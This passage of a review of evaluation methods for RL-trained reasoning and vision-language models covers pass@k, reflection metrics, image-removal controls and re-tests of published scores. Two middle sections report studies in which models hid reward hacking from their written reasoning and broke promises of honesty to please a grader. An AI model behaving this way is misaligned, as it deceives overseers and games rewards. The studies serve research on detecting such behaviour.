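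Dragoi and colleagues propose *Cover@τ*, the share of questions that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. In the invented example, Cover@0.2 is 0% for the base model and 70% for the trained one. If $G(\tau)$ is this share, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Pass@$k$ is thus a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. At $k = 1$, all thresholds count equally. At $k = 256$, 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.01, so the measure depends almost entirely on how many questions a model can solve, even if only rarely.

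On five mathematics tasks that differed from the training questions, a base model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time and 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. After GRPO, these figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. GSPO, a related method, did worse than GRPO at the lower threshold (20.3%) but better at the higher one (15.4%). Pass@1 does not show this difference because it was almost the same for both methods.

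These results show that RL makes models more reliable, which Yue and colleagues do not dispute. Guessing also cannot explain their programming results, where the curves crossed as well, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. For mathematics, they read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest problems it had answered. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K questions and for five of the six AIME 2024 questions they could judge.

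Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* by checking the reasoning on a larger scale. Their measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts an attempt as correct only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain several times. A 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its DAPO-trained version on ordinary pass@$k$, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every $k$ up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025. The trained model's advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and absent on Minerva.

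The result depends on the judge. If it occasionally accepts faulty reasoning, the base model benefits more because it produces more faulty solutions with correct answers. This error would hide an advantage of RL. Wrongly rejecting valid solutions is more worrying. If the judge does this more often when solutions are loosely written, and the base model writes more of those, RL would appear to have an advantage that it does not have. Wen and colleagues used three voting rules and manual checks to limit both errors, but they tested only one pair of models in this comparison.

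### Can RL add new abilities?

Whether the pass@$k$ curves cross depends on the benchmark as well as the training method. In *Beyond Pass@1*, a 2025 paper on generating new training problems from old ones, ordinary RLVR improved pass@$k$ on AIME at every $k$ up to 1,024, but on MATH-500 the starting model overtook the trained one at large $k$.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. If its true success rate on a question is 1/8, its pass@256 on that question is already practically 100%. More training on the question cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's responses less varied and reduce its chances on other questions. Between epochs 5 and 20 of their 20-epoch run, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided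 most of the loss in pass@256 and given up only 0.4 percentage points of pass@1.

They also trained a model only on questions it had just failed in all eight attempts. GRPO would learn nothing from eight wrong responses, but their method gives each one a reward of −1, which pushes the model away from it. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because it shows that the choice of training questions can reverse the effect Yue and colleagues observed.

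Their other evidence is that some questions the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, although a larger number became unsolvable. Chance could account for part of this. A question with a true success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of producing no correct answer in 256 attempts, so it can switch from "unsolvable" to "solvable" without the model changing. Repeating the 256 attempts with the untrained model would show how many questions switch by chance.

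*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, provides teacher guidance on them, and then uses RL to consolidate what the model has learned. Since the teacher supplies information that the base model lacked, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model can expand the range of problems a model solves. The result does not show whether RL could have expanded that range without the teacher.

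## What do reflection metrics measure, and do they track better reasoning?

Accuracy does not show how a model arrives at its answers. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero sometimes interrupted its solution with a phrase such as "Wait... let's re-evaluate" and tried a different approach. This became known as an "aha moment" and attracted attention because DeepSeek had not rewarded such behaviour, so the model seemed to have learned to correct itself. Other teams then took such phrases as a sign that their training was working. Ma and colleagues also treat reflective behaviour as a signal of effective RL, and measures of it form the third group of metrics in their MAYE scheme.

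### Fifteen words and five ratios

The MAYE scheme searches every response for 15 words and phrases. Eight are spellings of "recheck", "rethink", "reexamine" and "reevaluate", each with and without a hyphen after "re". The other seven are "reevaluation", "try again", "think again", "check again", "wait", "yet" and "verify". The scheme counts how often each term appears at every generation step and classes a response as reflective if it contains any of them.

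Five ratios relate reflection to correctness. In the formulas, $N$ is the number of responses in a batch, $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number of reflective ones, $N_+$ the number of correct ones and $N_{\text{ref}+}$ the number that are both. The last column gives each ratio for an invented batch of 896 responses, of which 120 are reflective, 320 correct and 30 both.

| Ratio | Formula | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
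| Reflective share of all responses | $N_{\text{ref}}/N$ | 120/896 = 13.4% |
| Reflective share of correct responses | $N_{\text{ref}+}/N_+$ | 30/320 = 9.4% |
| Reflective share of incorrect responses | $(N_{\text{ref}}-N_{\text{ref}+})/(N-N_+)$ | 90/576 = 15.6% |
| Accuracy of reflective responses | $N_{\text{ref}+}/N_{\text{ref}}$ | 30/120 = 25.0% |
| Accuracy of other responses | $(N_+-N_{\text{ref}+})/(N-N_{\text{ref}})$ | 290/776 = 37.4% |

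Reflective responses are correct 25.0% of the time and non-reflective responses 37.4%, so reflection looks harmful. Reflection is also more common among incorrect responses than among correct ones, but this adds no evidence because it necessarily follows from the difference in accuracy.

### How difficulty can reverse the comparison

Suppose that half of the responses in this batch answer hard questions and half answer easy ones:

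| | Reflective responses correct | Other responses correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard half | 14 of 100 (14%) | 35 of 348 (10%) |
| Easy half | 16 of 20 (80%) | 255 of 428 (60%) |
| Whole batch | 30 of 120 (25%) | 290 of 776 (37%) |

Reflective responses are more accurate than the others in each half but less accurate overall, because 83% of them answer hard questions, compared with 45% of the others. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. With the halves weighted equally, reflective responses average 47% and the others 35%, so the 12-point deficit becomes a 12-point lead. The raw ratios are the same whether or not the questions divide this way, so they cannot show whether reflection helps.

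A better comparison uses several responses to the same question from the same checkpoint. GRPO already generates these responses, but Ma and colleagues' logs lack them because their algorithm collects only one response per question in each round.

Even comparing responses to the same question can mislead, because a model may be more likely to reflect after it has made a mistake. Responses with reflection could then be less accurate on average even if reflection corrected some of them. Testing whether reflection helps requires an experiment that adds or removes it.

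### What the words catch

A word list also produces both false positives and false negatives. "Yet" and "wait" have ordinary uses, as in a problem about waiting times, and "verify" may introduce a routine step. The list misses "double-check", "reconsider" and "I made a mistake". Lists also differ between projects. The English list in *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a paper on models that reason longer than necessary, contains only "Wait" and "But", so "but" counts as reflection on that list but not on Ma and colleagues', which includes "re-examine" instead.

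Longer responses have more chances to contain a listed word. If each stretch of 100 tokens has a 3% chance of containing one, 11.5% of 400-token responses will count as reflective, and 21.6% of 800-token responses. The reflection ratio would nearly double even though the model used listed words at the same rate. Reporting the number of reflection words per thousand tokens would remove most of this effect.

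Nor do the words show whether the model found its error. Ma and colleagues print four responses as examples of reflection that led to a correct answer, and the quality varies greatly:

- In a problem about a right triangle, the model derives the impossible equation 144 = 9. It drops its approach and solves the problem with a correct theorem. This is a real correction.
- In another triangle problem, the model works out the square of 5√26 as 250, sees that this does not match the expected 650, and suspects the lengths given in the question. The lengths are fine, because the square is 650. The model never finds its slip, and gets the right answer by dividing two of the given lengths.
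- In a problem about an equilateral triangle, the model obtains an angle of 0°, announces a mistake and tries again. It then reaches the correct answer of 120° by adding two angles that it gives as 60° each, but one of them is really 30°.

All three would raise the measured accuracy of reflective responses by the same amount.

### What Ma and colleagues found

In all four of Ma and colleagues' experiments, the reflection ratio closely followed response length. They interpret this as evidence that reflection makes responses longer, which is plausible because checking takes extra text. But longer responses are also more likely to contain the words counted as reflection, which would produce the same correlation.

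Reflective responses remained a minority throughout, which limits how much they can contribute to overall accuracy. In the example batch, raising the accuracy of reflective responses from 25% to 35% would add only 1.3 points to overall accuracy. Ma and colleagues therefore attribute most of the improvement to responses without reflection words. In one experiment, the reflection ratio rose during training while the accuracy of reflective responses stayed between 20% and 30%. The model may not have gotten better at reflecting, or it may have kept reflecting mainly on questions it found difficult.

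These results weaken the case for treating reflection as a sign of successful training, as does the fact that models reflect before training. Ma and colleagues cite *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025), which observed that base models already produce reflective responses, and conclude that RL amplifies the behaviour without creating it. Qwen2.5-VL also reflected more than Qwen2-VL in every comparison, which Ma and colleagues suspect comes from its pretraining data. They had chosen the Qwen family partly because of a study by Gandhi and colleagues (2025) on cognitive behaviours that help models improve themselves. A high reflection ratio after training may therefore be due more to the choice of model than to RL. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing this ratio with the one at the first generation step, before any update.

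### Does reflection change the answer?

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, defined reflection by where answers appear instead of by a word list. They used a language model to find every possible final answer in a response, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. Human reviewers checked 426 of the answers the model found and judged that it had identified 94% of them correctly. The study covered 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks.

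More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure makes reflection look weaker than it is, because reflection can't fix a first answer that is already correct. If a model's first answers were right 80% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points would mean reflection had fixed more than a sixth of its errors. The definition also excludes any mistake the model catches before writing a first answer, such as the equation 144 = 9 in Ma and colleagues' example. Kang's results therefore apply to checking a finished solution rather than to self-correction in general.

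The study also shows that difficulty can bias the comparison in the opposite direction from the invented batch. On easy benchmarks, the models reached a first answer early and then went over it repeatedly, while on hard ones they spent more of the response reaching an answer. Reflection under this definition is therefore more common on easy questions, and a comparison that doesn't adjust for difficulty would make it look more helpful than it is.

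The same applies to length. Kang and colleagues note that longer reasoning tends to accompany higher accuracy, which has encouraged the belief that the extra text improves accuracy. They tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on worked solutions cut off at different points, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth. Every version of the training set had 28 million tokens. Models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

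Training on text full of reflection helped the models. Kang and colleagues suggest that it did so by exposing them to several ways of solving the same problem. The benefit did not come from learning to fix mistakes. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show how RL affects reflection.

Their method stops a response early, once the model has produced a few plausible answers. It saved 24.5% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use, but a loss of this size means that the later text had some value.

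### The same question, with and without a change of approach

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy at any point in a response, and followed them through training. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free a car. At up to 20 checkpoints per run, they sampled eight responses to every test question at each of four temperatures. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether the model had abandoned one approach for another. Its judgements agreed well with a majority vote of human reviewers.

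Such shifts occurred in 6.3% of more than a million responses, and did not become more common with training. In the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, responses with a shift were far less accurate than the rest:

| | Responses with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
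| All three together | 7.6% | 2.6% | 16.4% |

The last row is a real example of the difficulty problem. About 83% of the shifts happened in Rush Hour, which this model almost never solved, so the pooled figures mostly compare Rush Hour with the other tasks. In crosswords, responses with a shift were twice as likely to be right as responses without one.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also compared responses to the same question. In mathematics, a shift then went with a loss of 8.3 points instead of 18.4, so the questions themselves explained more than half of the raw gap. In crosswords, the advantage shrank from 10.5 points to 3.3 and was no longer significant. The remaining loss in mathematics is solid evidence that a shift is a bad sign for a response. It does not show that the shift caused the failure, because the model may have changed its approach after getting stuck.

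The paper also sets a stricter test for an "aha moment". The model must have failed the question at all earlier checkpoints, it must rarely have shifted on that question before, and its responses with a shift must now be more accurate than its responses to the question overall. Very few cases met all three conditions. Some of those may be due to chance, since a single correct response with a shift meets the last condition if the other seven responses are wrong.

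These findings come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and their fairly short training raised mathematics accuracy by 4 to 8 points. The paper also tested the much larger DeepSeek-R1, but it reports a shift rate of at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another, so it is unclear how often a strong reasoning model changes its approach.

In a test of whether reconsidering can help, the models answered each question again after being told, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy on crosswords rose by only 0.45 points. Because the comparison is between one pass and two, the extra attempt may account for some of the gain. Still, the test shows that a model can benefit from a prompt to reconsider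 even when its spontaneous changes of approach are associated with wrong answers.

### Judging the reasoning directly

Another option is to grade the reasoning itself. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities: whether the reasoning is internally consistent, whether its steps follow from one another, whether each step contributes to the solution, and whether the reasoning stays true to the problem. They rescaled the average to 0–100 and used only the 10% of responses in which the evaluated model was most confident, since real systems often select confident outputs.

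Two models that both solved 63.6% of MATH-500 scored 94.0 and 77.5. The method also detected a failure that accuracy and counts of reflection words would miss. Phi-4-Reasoning had the highest accuracy on its most confident responses, at 79.3%, but many of those responses consisted of a short correct solution followed by degenerate text. It scored 69.7, while a model with slightly lower accuracy scored 88.5.

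The grades are rough. Human raters came within one point of the judge 78% of the time, but two random picks from a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time. The correlation of 0.73 with human ratings is more reassuring. Any judge can grade only what the model wrote, and this one also saw the correct answer, which may have influenced its view of the reasoning.

### When the words change and the behaviour does not

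Training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example involving *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google wanted to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, and analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

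- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training.
- Features of the solutions that are typical of hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who tracked only the words would have reported a large improvement while hacking increased. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore exaggerates even the decline in openness.

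In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the change. Reflection words can be distorted in the same way if a reward depends on them, either directly or through a judge that gives higher scores for careful checking. Ma and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and the use of English, so their word counts avoid this distortion.

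### Measuring a disposition across checkpoints

Researchers can test a model without relying on what it says by changing what it believes and observing what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, applies this idea to *reward-seeking*, which it defines as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs. A model that aims to score well and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart.

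Højmark and colleagues fine-tune two copies of the same checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents written like ordinary pretraining text. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then take the same test, and the difference in their behaviour measures how much the belief about the grader matters. The researchers use fine-tuning rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because a model may disbelieve the prompt, or recognise a test and choose what it thinks the evaluator wants to see.

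They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
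| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so sampling noise accounts for only a few percentage points. The difference between the two percentages is more informative than either alone, because the documents also changed how often the model broke its promise overall. At the early checkpoint, both versions made the model break its promise less often than before, probably because both sets of documents discuss honesty at length.

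Later checkpoints might simply absorb any document more readily, so Højmark and colleagues checked for this with 14 programming tests and harmless preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks. The model increasingly followed the grader when the documents set the grader against users or developers, but the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little when they set two other parties against each other. The method also gave a sensible result on a model whose tendency was known in advance. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and 86 points for a version trained to hack its rewards.

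In a separate set of tests, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took the action aimed at pleasing it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, then, the model acted to please the grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

The o3 results follow a single training run, so they do not show how often RL has this effect. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, since a model may think about graders in programming exercises but not in ordinary conversation. The method takes more compute than counting words, because each checkpoint must be fine-tuned at least twice for each pair of beliefs.

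A similar experiment could test reflection with fewer resources. Researchers could insert an error into half-finished solutions, have each checkpoint complete them with and without the error, and compare the final accuracy. If the loss of accuracy from the error shrank during training, the model would be getting better at recovering from mistakes, whatever words it used.

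## What must be checked when the model also reads images?

A vision-language model's score can rise because the model reads images better, reasons better about what it has read, or guesses better without using the image. Suppose a geometry question asks for one side of a triangle and the figure gives the other two. A benchmark would give the same credit to a model that has stopped misreading a label, a model that always read the labels correctly but only now applies the right theorem, and a model that has learned that such exercises often use a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5.

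### Text-dominant and vision-dominant problems

Ma and colleagues call the mm_math5k problems *text-dominant*, because the image only supports the text, and the geometry3k problems *vision-dominant*, because the model must get key facts from the figure. These labels describe the questions rather than how a model answers them, and the MAYE scheme never withholds the image, so it cannot show how much of a gain on either dataset comes from using the image. Comparing the two datasets does not help much, because they also differ in size and amount of training. Only mm_math5k has test questions from another source, the MathVerse benchmark, so the results do not show whether gains on vision-dominant problems carry over to unfamiliar material.

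Ma and colleagues trained only the language model, so a better image encoder cannot explain their gains. The gains could still come from better perception, because the lower layers of the language model also process the image. Ma and colleagues noticed that small perceptual errors could remain even after a model had reflected on its answer.

### Taking the image away

The simplest control is to ask the same questions with and without the image. The difference in scores varies widely between benchmarks. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which tested five models, the image added 77 percentage points on DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, but only about 1 point on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found tasks where removing the images lowered scores by up to 60 points and others where it had little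 effect. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, a model scored 100% without images.

Some accuracy without the image is just luck. On the 960 questions of *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 57% to 94% with the image and still 49% to 60% without it, but the questions came with answer options. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting the score $c$ that random guessing would give:

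$$\text{share kept without the image} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image. Without the image, a three-billion-parameter model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on the BLINK benchmark and 85% on MathVerse's multiple-choice questions, so the two looked equally easy to answer blind. After the correction, it kept 27% on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse.

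A model may also refuse to answer when the image is missing. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions when asked without the image, and for 38% even with it. Counting missing answers as wrong would have exaggerated the importance of the image, so the study compared only questions the model answered both with and without it. For GPT-5.5, that left 805 of 4,751 questions.

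### Before and after training

Ye and colleagues measured accuracy with and without images before and after RL. They trained the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on Geometry3K, with the encoder frozen and three seeds per condition. The conditions differed only in what accompanied each training question:

| Accompanying the training questions | Accuracy with test images | Accuracy without test images |
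| --- | --- | --- |
| (untrained model) | 17.5% | 6.8% |
| Real images | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Descriptions of the images | 34.6% | 10.5% |
| Nothing | 31.2% | 11.2% |
| Gray rectangles | 30.0% | 10.0% |

Accuracy rose by 24 points when the model was tested with images and by only 4 without them (first two rows), but better vision probably explains only part of this difference. A model that saw no images during RL training still gained 14 points when tested with them, or 57% of the full gain. It had probably become better at geometry and applied this to what it could already read in the figures. Learning the answer format does not explain this gain, because the share was still about half on questions where the untrained model already gave a readable answer. In a model with seven billion parameters, training on gray rectangles produced 78% of the gain.

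Removing the image at test time shows whether a model's answers depend on the image. To find out whether the model learned from images, researchers also need a comparison model trained without them.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a very different result in *Thinking with Deltas*. They trained the seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on another set of visual problems. The trained model averaged 62.0% on six benchmarks with images and 58.3% with text only, and they conclude that RL turns such models into "blind reasoners". Showing that RL caused this requires the untrained model's score without images, which their comparison leaves out. The closest figure is 27.5%, from the untrained model with parts of each image covered. This suggests that RL greatly raised accuracy without images, although a partly covered image may mislead a model more than a missing one.

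The two studies disagree most clearly on Geometry3K, where Gao's trained model scored 34.1% without images and Ye's scored about 10%. The models differ in size and training data, but one of Gao's printed examples gives another reason for doubt. Without the image, a model lists sales figures for several shops that match those it read from the bar chart when it had the image, which it is unlikely to have done by guessing. The model may have seen the question before, it may have received some image information, or another AI model may have added the numbers by mistake when shortening the transcripts for publication.

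### Testing perception on its own

Swapping the image is a stricter test than removing it. Ye and colleagues made pairs of coordinate plots that differ in one detail, so the same question has a different correct answer for each plot. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer scores zero, so the score needs no correction for guessing.

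The perception test also varied how much help the question gave. A question could mark a point with an arrow and ask for its coordinate, only name the point, or give a clue such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate". After training on Geometry3K with real images, the smaller model improved by 14.3 points at reading marked values but by only 1.8 points at finding named ones, a gain indistinguishable from zero. Training with gray rectangles instead of the images improved the reading of marked values by almost as much, 13.8 points. Even a gain on a perception test may therefore depend little on the content of the training images.

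Perception can also get worse while the benchmark score rises. In two runs with the encoder unfrozen, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while the score for finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. These runs were also four times as long and used unfiltered questions, so training the encoder may not have caused the decline.

RL can improve perception when the training questions require it. Ye and colleagues trained the larger model on plots where the question gave only a clue to the right point. On plots with 20 points, more crowded than any in training, its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Training on gray rectangles for 30 steps brought almost no gain. The encoder stayed frozen, so the language model alone had learned to use the image better. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) also reports gains with a frozen encoder,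 on questions that models could not answer from the text alone.

### Which part of the model changes?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, looked for the effect of RL inside the model. They studied three published training recipes, each of which applied SFT and then RL to a Qwen model, and scored three abilities separately:

- *Vision* is the share of general image questions that the model answers correctly with the image but not with a black one.
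- *Vision-to-reasoning* is the share of visual mathematics problems that it solves both from the image and from a written description of it.
- *Reasoning* is accuracy on text-only mathematics.

| | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 38 | 46 | 63 |
| OpenMMReasoner, after SFT → after RL | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1, after SFT → after RL | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
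| ReVisual-R1, after SFT → after RL | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Average accuracy on ordinary visual benchmarks rose at both stages of every recipe. But during RL, vision performance fell in two of the three recipes, and only vision-to-reasoning performance improved in all three. Li and colleagues therefore consider benchmark scores insufficient.

However, their vision score also falls when a model gets better at guessing without the image. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with the image, and 20 of those correctly with a black image, it scores 50. If it later guesses 30 of the 70 correctly with the black image, it scores 40, even though its vision is no worse. Reporting accuracy both with the real image and with the black one would avoid this problem.

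Li and colleagues divided the language model's 28 layers into early, middle and late blocks to locate these abilities. In the untrained model, they replaced the image information at one layer with that of a slightly different image, which changed the answers mainly when the layer was early or middle. They also skipped one layer at a time while the model did text-only mathematics, and skipping late layers did the most damage. They then compared the weights before and after training and found that SFT and RL both changed the middle layers most, but RL's changes to the middle and late layers were concentrated in fewer directions.

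Finally, they merged models by copying the middle and late layers of each RL-trained model into its SFT version. In all three recipes, the merged model scored 3 to 5 points higher than the SFT version on vision-to-reasoning and 1 to 4 points higher on reasoning. They conclude that RL mainly refines these layers, which helps the model connect visual input to its reasoning.

The evidence for this location is weaker than the evidence for scoring abilities separately. In MMR1, copying only the early layers raised reasoning from 60 to 79, far above the 62 of the full RL model. All the scores in this experiment are whole numbers, which would fit sets of 100 questions, and on sets that small a change of a few points could be chance. Li and colleagues also repeated RL with one block frozen at a time. With the late layers frozen, reasoning still rose from 26 to 34, as it did in ordinary RL, although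 they write that freezing those layers eliminated the gains.

### Test questions from another source

Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026), in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, show how much results can depend on the source of the test questions. They trained on Geometry3K and tested on 601 questions from the same dataset and about 10,000 from five other benchmarks. Adding noise to the training images, an earlier method, lowered accuracy on Geometry3K by 0.8 points but raised the average on the other benchmarks by 4.2. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, WeMath, which rose by 15.2 points, while the other four rose by 1.4 on average. A scheme should therefore require a score for each benchmark as well as the average.

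### Comparing checkpoints or comparing methods

Jerge and colleagues propose adding noise to the model's internal state instead, for half of the responses in each GRPO group. In their main comparison, this raised average accuracy on the outside benchmarks from 52.0% to 53.0%. They tested such differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. If the models were equally good, each would be expected to answer about half of these correctly.

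With 10,000 questions, this test can detect small differences between two checkpoints, but it does not account for variance between training seeds, so it cannot show that one method is better. Suppose there are 2,000 questions that exactly one of the two checkpoints answers correctly. A difference of 0.9 points is then significant. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, almost half of all comparisons between two runs of the *same* method would be significant, because the checkpoints really would differ.

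Jerge and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their tests compare specific checkpoints. They trained most configurations once and three of them twice. Their method's gain over ordinary GRPO was 1.0 point with one seed (p = 0.0007) and 0.7 with the other (p = 0.090). Combining the answers from both seeds gives p = 0.00027, but this only increases the number of answers compared, and each method still has just two training runs. The results at other noise levels also call for caution, because three of the four levels beat ordinary GRPO but the second-highest scored 50.7%, below the baseline.

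In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied which SFT examples best prepare a model for RL when the model can zoom into an image or run code. They trained their two main conditions with three seeds each. One condition used examples with at least four tool calls, and the other kept only those with the most reasoning before each call. After the same RL training, the filtered examples gave an average accuracy of 69.58%, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points between seeds. The full set gave 67.47%, with a standard deviation of 1.08 points.

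Filtering led by 3.51 points in the main run but by an average of only 1.4 in the two repetitions, which lowered the mean lead to 2.11. It won with every seed, which is encouraging, but Welch's test on the three runs per condition gives a p-value of about 0.07.

Hu and colleagues repeated only these two conditions. They also tried to show that the length of the reasoning mattered, and not just the mix of examples the filter selected. In a single run, randomly chosen examples with a similar mix scored 1.36 points lower than the filtered ones. The full set's scores varied by 1.08 points between seeds, so a gap of that size could easily be luck.

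## Do published gains hold up when they are re-tested?

When developers release a checkpoint, other researchers can test it again without repeating the training, although such a re-test leaves out training-seed variance.

### One set-up for 33 models

In 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested 33 models on six mathematics benchmarks. They ran every model with the same evaluation program on the same type of rented GPU, and gave each one a suitable prompt format and its own best sampling settings. Scores on AIME and AMC are averages over ten decodings, and scores on the three larger benchmarks are averages over three. Nine of the models came from applying RL to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B. These are the results for six of them:

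| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 48.0 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 49.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 50.3 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 51.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 53.0 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. But FastCuRL has practically the same average, and its 4.7-point gain on AIME 2025 is barely significant if decoding is the only source of noise (t = 2.3). DeepScaleR stands out only under a stricter standard that also counts question-sampling error. A gain on 30 questions then has to exceed about 7 points, and DeepScaleR is the only model that passes in both years.

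One of their arguments makes the RL models look weaker than they are. They point out that the improvements on AIME 2024 fall within the range of R1-Distill-1.5B's scores over repeated evaluations. But that range is for single evaluations, and an average over ten evaluations varies much less.

RL improved scores more when it started from a base model, one with no post-training. Three RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 76.5% to 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for the base model. Qwen's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%, so RL still improved the model less than the developer's post-training did. The main exception was Open Reasoner Zero, which started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. It beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version of that model on five of the six benchmarks, but scored lower on Minerva (31.6% against 34.9%).

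Some of the gains over base models disappeared on newer questions. LIMR, one of the three RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 10.0 points above the base model on AIME 2024 but 0.9 points below it on AIME 2025. For another, Oat-Zero, the gain shrank from 7.3 points to 0.1. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

### Reported scores and repeated scores

Tu and colleagues compared published scores with their own, using 32 decodings per question and the same prompts and answer checker for all models. Their AIME 2024 results agree fairly well with Hochlehnert's where the two teams tested the same model:

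| AIME 2024 (%) | Reported by developers | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 30.9 | 29.7 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6 | 66.5 | not tested |
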